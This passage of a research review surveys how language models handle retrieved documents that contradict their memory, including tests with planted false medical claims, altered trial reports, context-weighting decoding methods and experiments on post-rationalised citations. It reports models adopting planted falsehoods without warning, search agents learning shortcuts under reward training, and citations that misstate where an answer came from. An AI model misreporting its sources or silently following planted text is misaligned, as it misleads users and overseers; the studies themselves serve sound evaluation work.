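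Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. For example, if "Rome" replaces "Paris" in a text about the capital of France, the text may still mention the Seine, which does not fit the new name. The amount of evidence also mattered. When Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages, models gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

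Other experiments compared popular facts with rare ones and found that models are more likely to keep their memorised answer over a contradicting document when the fact is popular. Augenstein's group then found that models do this most with facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that popularity was a weaker and less consistent predictor than changeability.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) summarises a study by Kortukov and colleagues that tested models on real documents. The models updated their answers more reliably than they had in the artificial tests. But if the wrong answer they had memorised appeared anywhere in the document, they were more likely to keep it. This could happen when a revised guideline describes the advice it replaces.

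### The task and the wording of the prompt

In most of these experiments, researchers asked models to answer from the passage. Sun and colleagues suspected that a conflict between passage and memory would have different effects in other tasks. They identified facts on which a model gave the same answer however they worded the question, then prepared three passages for each fact: one that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to boulders from an impact, the plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

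The models then did five tasks with these passages: copying a sentence, answering from the passage alone, answering from memory alone, reporting both views, and answering from two passages as in a RAG system. Contradictions had little effect on copying but reduced performance on the other tasks.

When told to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time if the passage matched its memory, 71.8% if the passage was absurd, and 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted its memory. Memory also interfered when the model was supposed to use only the passage, as it scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its memory.

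Asking models for an explanation or repeating the passage made them rely more on the passage. This helped when the passage was the right source to use, but hurt when the model's memory was the right source. Sun and colleagues also found that a model's memory can bias how it grades other models' answers, which is a concern for the medical audits that used a model as the judge.

Jeripity Venkata proposes that the literature has mixed up three situations, or "regimes". In the first, the model sees a single document, and its quality matters most. In the second, the model answers before it sees the document, and the outcome depends on how well it knows the fact. In the third, the prompt tells the model which source to use. He tested five models on 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with a one-sentence false claim as the document. The final two columns come from a subset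 of 100 facts.

| Model | Followed the false document when it came alone | After giving its own answer first | When told to use only the document | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
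| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

How well known a fact was mattered mainly after a model had committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the least-known facts and 71.0% of the best-known ones, while Llama switched for 84.6% and 53.8%. DeepSeek's 53.4% overstates its reliance on memory, because it gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases.

The instruction had by far the largest effect. Developers can make use of this, but it also means that the results of a conflict experiment depend partly on its prompt. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the memorised answers were often wrong. The claim about document quality rests on the older studies, because every false document here was a single sentence of the same kind.

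GPT-5.5's 6.1% looks far better than GPT-5.2's poor result with plausible passages. GPT-5.5 may be better at following the instruction, but the tests also differed. Jeripity Venkata warned the model in his prompt that the document might contain errors, and his documents contained no supporting detail. Sun and colleagues' passages are closer to medical evidence, which usually comes in long, detailed reports.

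### Trials of heroin, toasters and bowling balls

A systematic review combines the trials of a treatment to judge whether it works. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, altered the trial reports behind such reviews to create a test called MedCounterFact. They started with 203 questions that experts had written from Cochrane reviews, a respected series of systematic reviews. Each question comes with the relevant trial reports, usually one to three, and asks whether, based on them, an outcome is higher, lower or no different with a treatment than with a comparison such as a placebo. The correct answer comes from the review.

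For each question, GPT-5-mini produced four altered versions. It replaced every mention of the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with one of the following:

- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex";
- another real treatment, such as penicillin or insulin, usually one for a different condition;
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card;
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin, with "toxic dose" added where an overdose can kill.

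The rest of the text, including the results, stayed the same. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the poison versions, which left 809 items.

The team tested nine models, from small open models with 7 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. One of the small models, HuatuoGPT-o1, had extra medical training. Each model answered four prompts: the question alone, the question with the trial reports, the same with an instruction to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer, and the same with encouragement to be sceptical. The possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain". The models also answered in free text, which another model sorted into the same four categories.

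When given only the question, models often chose "uncertain" for the false treatments. When they also received the altered reports, they chose "uncertain" less often, and their answers matched the original review about as often as they did for the real drug. No memorised text reports these trials, so the answers must have come largely from the documents. Later provenance tests use the same kind of replacement.

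The clinician prompt made no difference. The sceptical prompt raised the share of "uncertain" answers, but it did little to help models distinguish false treatments, such as a bowling ball, from real ones. Even with this prompt, each model's share of "uncertain" answers was, on average, at most 13 percentage points higher for false treatments than for real ones. The largest models did no better than the small ones, and neither medical training nor training to reason step by step helped noticeably.

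A possible reason is that the reports had determined the answer before the models wrote anything. Mo and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to each of the four answers at the start. The probability was spread over several answers without the reports but concentrated on one when they were included, with almost none left on "uncertain". The pattern was similar for poisons and real drugs.

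### What the reasoning traces showed

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the responses by whether this reasoning explicitly called the treatment implausible. Such statements were uncommon without the reports and nearly absent with them. In one of the exceptions, a model wrote that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability.

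Some traces contained a hint of doubt followed by an explanation that removed it. In one, "SIM card" was reinterpreted as possibly meaning a flat, perhaps absorbable material. Without the reports, often more than 80% of the traces about everyday objects contained this kind of reinterpretation, but the share dropped sharply when the reports were included. Other traces contained no doubt, such as one with a plan to calculate the difference between the "ladder" group and the standard group. For poisons, up to 80% of outputs showed no awareness of a problem when the reports were included.

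Mo and colleagues also examined how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, internally represented the word "toaster" as it read. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's representations of objects from those of real treatments, then applied it to each mention of "toaster". The representation resembled that of an object at the first mentions, but consistently resembled that of a treatment after about six. It did not shift fully when the team scattered the word through unrelated sentences from trial reports, so the medical setting alone does not explain the change.

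The researchers conclude that the model's knowledge of toasters was briefly active before the context overrode it, but their evidence is one word in one small model. The model represented the word differently in this text, but that does not prove it had lost its knowledge of toasters.

Two attempted remedies had little effect on the two small models tested. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the reports and added warnings about implausible or dangerous evidence. In the other, each model first answered from memory and then received that answer alongside the reports. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

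The wording of the questions partly explains these results. The models were asked what is true "given these studies", so "higher" can be an accurate summary of the altered reports. For a nonsense word it may even be the best answer, because a new drug's name looks much like "blirbex" to a model trained before the drug existed. Since only the name changed, the reports also still described the original drug's doses and effects, and a model could have taken the odd name for a mistake. But a doctor who noticed such a mistake would mention it. An answer that favours heroin is dangerous because it gives no warning. Mo and colleagues leave open exactly when a model should stop following its documents.

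### A single false sentence

MedCounterFact does not establish whether a model already knew the right answer to each question. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) checked this by first asking 11 model configurations (some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning) 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. It then repeated the questions with one false sentence added in support of a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers.

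Models that were more accurate without the false sentence sometimes lost more of their correct answers when it was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to high reasoning, scored 83.5% without the sentence and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3%, but Gemini lost 65.0% of its correct answers and GPT-5.4 lost 36.1%. False sentences attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, overturned the most correct answers, at 69.5%.

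These figures may be somewhat too high. Clinicians and clinical researchers reviewed a sample of the items and judged that the original answer was still correct after the addition in only 84.3% of them. In the rest, a model could have had a good reason to change its answer.

The false sentence can mislead a model without containing any evidence. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 of these questions to compare the fabricated medical claim with a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the assertion. The two open models were more easily misled but showed the same pattern. An assertion attributed to the patient had much less influence than one attributed to an authority or to nobody, so a chatbot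 may be at less risk from patients' mistaken claims than from official-looking web pages.

### Abstracts that contradict one another

A search can also return documents that disagree with each other. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, studied this with 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia. They asked six standard questions about each medicine, such as how to take it and what side effects it has, and used the official patient leaflet as the correct answer. Five open models answered from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. The system supplied either the five abstracts ranked highest for relevance and variety, the five that contradicted the others most, or the five that contradicted them least.

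The main measure was word overlap between an answer and the leaflet, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper reports an average drop of 18.2% when models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of the highest-ranked ones, but its scores for the five models give a drop of about 12%. Mixtral's score fell furthest, from 0.163 to 0.131.

Contradictions probably caused only part of this drop. The least contradictory abstracts also lowered the average score, by about 9%, perhaps because they were less relevant to the question. The difference between the most and least contradictory sets was under 4%. Word overlap is also a crude measure of medical accuracy, since a correct answer in different words scores badly and an answer with the wrong dose can score well. The study gives better evidence that contradictory abstracts are common than of how much harm they do. An automatic classifier gave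 high contradiction scores to around half or more of the abstracts from 2010 to 2025.

### Outdated memory or a false document

A model should follow its documents when its memory is out of date. If it learned from the 2024 urology guideline that doctors should consider sacituzumab govitecan, it should drop that advice when given the 2025 edition. Rejecting every document that contradicts its memory would exclude the revisions that retrieval is meant to supply, but accepting every document would lead it to repeat whatever a forged or mistaken guideline recommends.

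A model can also harm patients by failing to follow a good document. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from the test by Zeng and colleagues, all from models that had received both an old recommendation and the updated evidence. Of these answers, 144 did not fully incorporate the update, and 61 of those 144 were clinically incorrect.

Zeng and colleagues also told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prioritise the updated evidence. The share of answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that fully incorporated the update barely changed (58.5% to 59.3%). The model was therefore making other mistakes with the new text.

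Plausibility is a poor guide to which documents deserve trust. It would rule out a trial of bowling balls, but a real guideline change and a careful forgery can both seem plausible to a model that has memorised the old advice. Claims of authority are also an unreliable guide, because the false claims in Zhou and colleagues' test were most persuasive when they included a claim of authority. A RAG system could instead check where a document was published, whether a newer version exists and whether independent sources agree.

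When Zhou and colleagues gave models a true statement for the correct option alongside false statements for all the others, average accuracy recovered to 70.5%. The models still abandoned 18.7% of the answers they had originally got right, but the true statements helped them with questions they had got wrong, which raised the average.

Augenstein's group compared artificial test passages with documents retrieved for real claims and found that the real documents rarely conflicted with the model's memory. The artificial tests also overstated how often models resist a document. The failure rates in these experiments therefore show what happens once a conflict occurs, but are little guide to how many ordinary answers contain one.

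### Whether newer models point out the conflict

A model can flag that the document disagrees with what it learned in training, so that the reader can check, instead of settling the conflict silently. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five recent models do this: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then generated documents supporting a wrong answer. For comparison, they used two existing sets of conflict questions.

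In the multiple-choice version, the models wrote a short justification with each answer. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep their correct answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so a user who sees only the final response would miss some of these mentions.

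The team then placed the false documents in realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often than the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes tasks, but when it complied, it was less likely to mention the conflict. These two were the only models that complied less often when the stakes were higher.

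The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. Readers need the warning most for plausible errors, which they are least likely to notice themselves. These rates are probably an improvement on MedCounterFact, where older models rarely questioned even a poison, though the prompts differed too much for a direct comparison. The models rather than experts scored the documents' plausibility, so a specialist might rank them differently. The tests also used no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and a hospital could add one that asks the model to report conflicts.

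Linzmayer and Elhadad found a similar omission in medical answers. GPT-5.4's visible response did not mention the fabricated claim in 52% of cases and the bare assertion in 87%. The model had nearly always rejected the fabricated claim when it did not mention it, and only 2% of those responses chose the wrong option, compared with 61% of the responses that did not mention the bare assertion. When an answer does not mention a suspicious passage, the model may therefore have ignored the passage or relied on it.

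The influence is easier to detect in a model's full reasoning than in its final response. With guidance on what to look for, a monitoring model that read an open model's full reasoning caught 78% of the misled decisions, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When it read final responses instead, it caught at most 32% for any model. Developers of leading commercial models usually withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital could not run this check on those models.

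### Adjusting how much the document counts

Developers can also shift the balance between document and memory while the model is generating its answer. *Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2024), compares the model's predictions with and without the document. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a score called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. The method computes these scores twice and combines them:

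adjusted logit = (1 + a) · logit(with context) − a · logit(without context)

The number *a* sets the strength of the adjustment. At zero, the model answers as usual. A positive value favours tokens that the document made more likely and penalises those that were already likely from memory.

Suppose a model has memorised that drug A is the recommended treatment, while the retrieved guideline recommends drug B. With made-up scores for these two candidates, the calculation looks like this:

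| | Drug A | Drug B | Probability of drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the guideline | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Logit with the guideline | 3.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Adjusted, a = 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 68% |
| Adjusted, a = 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 88% |

For drug B at a = 0.5, the sum is 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.25. The guideline had made drug B more likely, but not enough to overtake drug A, and the adjustment puts it ahead. The calculation does not depend on whether the guideline is genuine.

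*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) makes this objection to context-aware decoding and several of its successors, all of which presume that the document is trustworthy. It rewrites them in one formula:

q(y) ∝ p_memory(y)^(1−τ) · p_context(y)^τ

Here p_memory and p_context are the probabilities of a token y without and with the document, and q is the adjusted probability. Context-aware decoding corresponds to τ = 1 + a. At τ = 1 the model answers normally with the document in its input, and at τ = 0 it answers as if the document were absent. The paper proposes choosing between the two distributions at each token based on signs of conflict, so that the document's influence does not always increase.

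*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes another method, which first predicts whether the document conflicts with the model's memory. The method adjusts the answer only if it predicts a conflict, and it varies the strength of the adjustment from token to token, whereas context-aware decoding uses one fixed strength.

It can be hard to change how much a large model relies on documents by comparing its own outputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, therefore train two small models, one to follow documents and one to follow memory. They multiply the difference between the small models' scores by an adjustable number, α, and add the result to the large model's scores. The table shows how strongly two large models followed documents that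 contradicted their memory, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives more weight to harder questions.

| Method | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Prompting | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.0 | 67.7 |
| Two small models | 66.7 | 89.3 |

Context-aware decoding raised Qwen's score considerably but did not improve Llama's. The documents in this test were deliberately false, so a higher score means the model adopted more invented answers. The score is a fair measure of control over the model, but it does not show that the answers became more accurate.

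The control also works in reverse. Setting α to −2 made both models rely more on their memory, lowering the score by 15.9 points for Llama and 32.8 for Qwen. Strong settings also reduced general ability somewhat. Qwen's average on a sample of general-knowledge tests fell from 86.5% to 83.1% at α = 2 and to 85.0% at α = −2. Augenstein's group compared a wide range of techniques, from prompts to changes inside the model, and found that none was best everywhere.

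All these methods still need a person or a signal to determine when the document deserves more weight. *CLEAR* (2026), a framework for medical questions, first makes the disagreement explicit by producing separate answers from memory, a curated collection and a web search, then weighs them against one another. Mo and colleagues tried a similar remedy without much success, showing a model its own closed-book answer beside the trial reports. But their models had only false reports to compare with memory, whereas *CLEAR* can also check a suspicious web page against the curated collection.

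## Citations that move when a few words are planted

Wallat and colleagues designed a test to look for post-rationalised citations, which a reader cannot tell from faithful ones. It relies on a simple requirement: if someone adds irrelevant text to the input and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from a few retrieved passages and cites a passage for each statement.
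2. The researchers copy a few words from one statement and add them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again from the altered passages, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

In one example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about the actor that mentions the role. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though the input still included passage 1, which supported the claim.

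### The original test on Command R+

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. The published version of the study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), reports results for three kinds of passage.

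| Passage that received the planted words | Cases tested | Cases in which the model repeated the statement | Of these, cases in which it cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited in the first answer for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

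In one case, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. After the researchers added the name "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage as well.

The model cited the relevant passages far more often than the random ones. Word matching alone should have produced similar rates, so the gap suggests that a passage's topic also matters. Passage order may have contributed to the gap, because the random passages came last in the input and Command R+ cited the first passage more than twice as often as the fifth. But the search had put its best results first, so the model may have favoured early passages for their content rather than their position.

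The new citations would be legitimate if the altered passages had supplied the answers. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered passage it had cited in each case. The model reproduced the statement in only 14–21% of cases, compared with roughly 30–40% when it received passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim. Even 30–40% is surprisingly low, which may mean that some of the original citations were unfaithful, but answers also tend to vary when the input changes.

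### Comparing with a run in which nothing is planted

A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which the model answers from the same passages with the planted words removed. They subtract one rate from the other:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | control)

For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and because the model always chose the most probable next token, it repeated its original answer, which did not cite the passage for the claim. On Natural Questions, Qwen cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%), and all 52 citations are therefore due to the planted words.

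The random condition needed new runs because the researchers both replace one uncited passage with a passage from another question and plant words in the replacement. Without the planted words, the models cited the replacement passage for the claim in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%), so the correction is very small.

The control matters most for passages that the first answer cited for another statement. Suppose the first sentence of an answer cites passage 1 and the next cites passage 3. The researchers copy words from the first sentence into passage 3, then check whether the new answer cites passage 3 anywhere. On Natural Questions, all 69 original answers already cited the passage to be altered, because the researchers chose it on that basis, so the control rate is 100%. After planting, 58 of the 69 new answers (84%) cited it, which gives an attributable rate of −15.9 percentage points.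 Planting could not add any citations by this measure, and changing the input made the model drop some.

Counting only the citation attached to the copied sentence avoids the problem. By that measure, the planted words moved the citation in 9 of the 69 cases, and the control rate was zero. The table shows this stricter measure for all three conditions and four sets of questions. The first three sets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses text from other websites.

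| Questions | Relevant, uncited | Random | Cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate in the last column. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the first column as roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions, but their counts add up to 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. They do not know why RAGTruth's rates are lower, but its answers are longer and draw on different sources. A rate from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave on another.

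The control does not necessarily undermine the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for passages cited for another statement. They describe checking whether the model cited the altered passage for the *same* statement, which is the stricter measure. But they did not run a control of their own, so it is unclear how much of the 55% the planted words caused.

### Why 57% became 14%

Both studies used Natural Questions and planted words in relevant but uncited passages, yet one reports 57% and the other 14.0%. The models are very different. Qwen is a general-purpose model with about 7 billion parameters, while Command R+ is much larger and has special training in citing documents. The experiments also differed in several other ways:

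- **Number of citations.** Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the others, as it did with Carl Weathers. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original one. This probably accounts for much of the gap.
- **Planted text.** Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, typically about four tokens and often just a name. Qwen does not, so Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words with the most letters. Their text was usually a little longer, but it could be an incomplete phrase that did not contain the answer.
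- **Answers counted.** Wallat and colleagues discarded the 30–37% of cases in which the new answer did not repeat the statement. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. If none of the discarded answers had cited the altered passage for the statement, counting them would reduce the 57% to 39% and the 55% to 35%.
- **Choice of passages.** Command R+ had itself judged its uncited passages relevant before it answered. Khan and Bhuyan used any uncited passage that the search returned, and some of these were probably less tempting to cite.

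Khan and Bhuyan object to discarding cases, because a repeated statement does not show that the planted words had any effect. Even when they planted nothing, the chosen words reappeared in 60–74% of answers, because the model had originally written them. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. For random passages, the two studies obtained similar rates on Natural Questions (12% and 10.8%).

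### Search agents trained to give correct answers

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train some models to run their own searches. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it, so differences in the original model could not explain the results.

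The agents' rewards differed slightly. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rewarded only a final answer that exactly matched the reference answer. They instructed the agent to give a short answer and did not mention citations. In *ReSearch* (2025), the reward depended on how much the agent's answer overlapped with the reference and whether it used the required format.

The third agent, in *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also had to copy out relevant evidence before answering. A different model then tried to answer the question from that evidence alone, and the agent received a larger reward if this answer was right. The extra reward encourages the agent to find useful evidence, but it does not test whether the agent's own answer depended on that evidence. None of the three rewards would fall if the agent attached the wrong citation to a correct answer.

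Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' own searches and gave all four models the same five passages and the same instructions. The table shows how often the planted words moved a citation to a relevant but previously uncited passage.

| Questions | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
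| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did significantly better than the original model. R-Search's rate was higher than the original's on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (3.0 percentage points). The difference was not significant in the random condition, so the evidence that R-Search's training made its citations worse is weak.

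The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, enough to halve the original rate of 14.0% on Natural Questions. It could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. For Search-R1, for example, the 95% confidence interval on those questions runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2.

The setting may also have hidden an effect. The agents had learned to search repeatedly, and some may have declined to answer when they would normally have searched again. Search-R1 declined 42% of Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model. If it skipped the questions that were hardest to cite correctly, its rate would look better than it should. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any further training on search data. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a model trained on the same data without reinforcement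 learning.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, tested agents that did search for themselves, but measured whether the cited pages supported the facts behind an answer, not whether the agents used those pages. They divided each difficult question into about ten facts that an agent needed to establish. Before reinforcement learning, their larger agent cited an average of 3.8 web pages per answer, which supported an average of 6.2 facts. Rewarding only correct answers reduced these averages to 3.5 pages and 5.3 facts, apparently because the agent learned shortcuts, such as guessing from the last few clues without checking the others. When the researchers also rewarded supported facts, the averages rose to 4.3 pages and 6.6 facts.

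*Beyond Correctness* (2025) examines whether the written reasoning of Search-R1 and ReSearch matches the evidence they retrieve. This is a different kind of faithfulness from faithful citation, since an agent could describe its search accurately and still cite the wrong passage.

### Rewarding the citation as well as the answer

Other training experiments suggest that citations need their own reward. *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables and cite individual cells. Removing the reward for what the paper calls faithfulness lowered that score from 0.977 to 0.117 in one model, while its answers stayed about as accurate. The model still cited real cells in the correct format, but its choice of cells was essentially random. *REFACT* (2026) found that rewards for format and correct answers brought only modest and inconsistent gains. Its models performed best on average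 when training also checked whether the cited content could answer the question.

A post-rationalised citation can still earn a reward for support. *SelfCite* (2025) instead rewards a citation according to its effect on the model's own predictions. Let r be the statement, C the full set of passages and E the cited sentences. The reward adds the drop in probability when the cited sentences are removed to the change when only those sentences remain:

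reward = [log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)] + [log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)]

The two log p(r | C) terms cancel:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward is high when the model is likely to write the statement from the cited sentences alone and unlikely to write it without them. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness than checking whether the cited sentences support the statement. But like other methods based on removing text, it gives little credit to the right passage if the model has memorised the fact.

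Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test during training. The system would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalise it if the citation moved. This would take little compute because it needs no other model as a judge. They have not tried it. A model might learn only to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, where Khan and Bhuyan always placed them. Varying the position and wording would make that shortcut harder.

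### What a moved citation proves

A citation that moves shows that the model's choice of source can depend on a few matching words. Similarly, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reports that another small model relies heavily on matching names when it decides whether to cite. Ordinary documents can cause the same problem without any planted words. Matching words could explain why Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez* for a rule that the decision overturned, although the model may have misread the case.

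A citation can move whether the answer came from memory or from retrieved evidence, so this result does not prove that the model relied on memory. The model may have read Heath Ledger's name in passage 1 both times, then chosen the citation by searching for matching words. In that case the new citation is wrong, but the answer still came from retrieved evidence. The model may instead have known the answer from training and post-rationalised both citations.

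A citation that does not move may also be unfaithful, because a model could answer from memory and then cite a document whose meaning matches its answer. Planted words would not affect that choice. The 57% and 14.0% therefore measure how often planted words attracted citations, and do not show what share of a model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, although both papers summarise their results that way.

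Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the model may have been following its instructions. They had told it to answer using only the passages, and after planting, the altered passage contained some of the claim's words. This is plausible in the Batman example, where the planted words follow a sentence about the Joker and a reader might mentally complete the phrase. It is less plausible for Carl Weathers in the Nixon passage, which has no connection with *Rocky*. The researchers have not checked by hand how often each explanation applies.

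Wallat and colleagues also note that the added words might change how the model arrives at its answer, even if the answer stays the same, and they suggest examining the model's internal activity to find out. A more direct test of where an answer came from is to change the relevant fact in a cited passage and see whether the answer changes. They left that test to later work.

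## Changing a fact in the sources to see which answers follow

Suppose a model answers that Tughril Beg founded the Seljuk Empire in 1037, and the retrieved passages give the same year. A researcher can change 1037 to 1866 everywhere in those passages and ask the question again. If the model now answers 1866, it took the year from the passages. If it still answers 1037, the year came from memory, because the input no longer contains it.

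Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used this kind of edit to create knowledge conflicts. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, turned the edit into a provenance test for answers with citations. They call it counterfactual value substitution, and it works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
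2. A program picks a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips any number in the question, because the model could copy it from there.
3. The program replaces the number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers again. The claim counts as *contextual* if the answer gives the new number and *parametric* if it gives the old one.

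In their Seljuk case, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037 again and cited two of the altered passages. When the program changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered "June 29, 1967". That answer is absurd but contextual, so its citations correctly identify where the year came from.

### Rates for six models

The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 800 general-knowledge questions. Depending on the model, 542 to 613 of the answers contained a number that the program could edit.

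| Model | Claims with a clear label | Parametric claims | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with model size, although the intervals for the three largest models overlap. Longpre and colleagues had found a similar trend in models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On questions from the training data, or similar ones, the share of memorised answers rose from under 15% to at least 50%.

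A model can have a low rate without being careful with its sources. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a model may score low on the measure Longpre and colleagues used because it never knew the original answer. A model that never learned the year can only copy the one in the source, which is probably the main reason the smallest Qwen's rate is only 1.2%.

Llama's rate was about twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so size is not the only influence. The prompt also affected the rate, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 5.4% with no worked examples and 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite, which gives it more citable claims to get wrong. But the rate is a share of all labelled claims, cited or not, so citing more would not by itself raise it.

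The number of passages made no clear difference. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 9.1% with one passage and 7.7% with ten, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### How far the year moved

By default, the program moved a year by 18 to 40 years. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with smaller and larger changes on two models.

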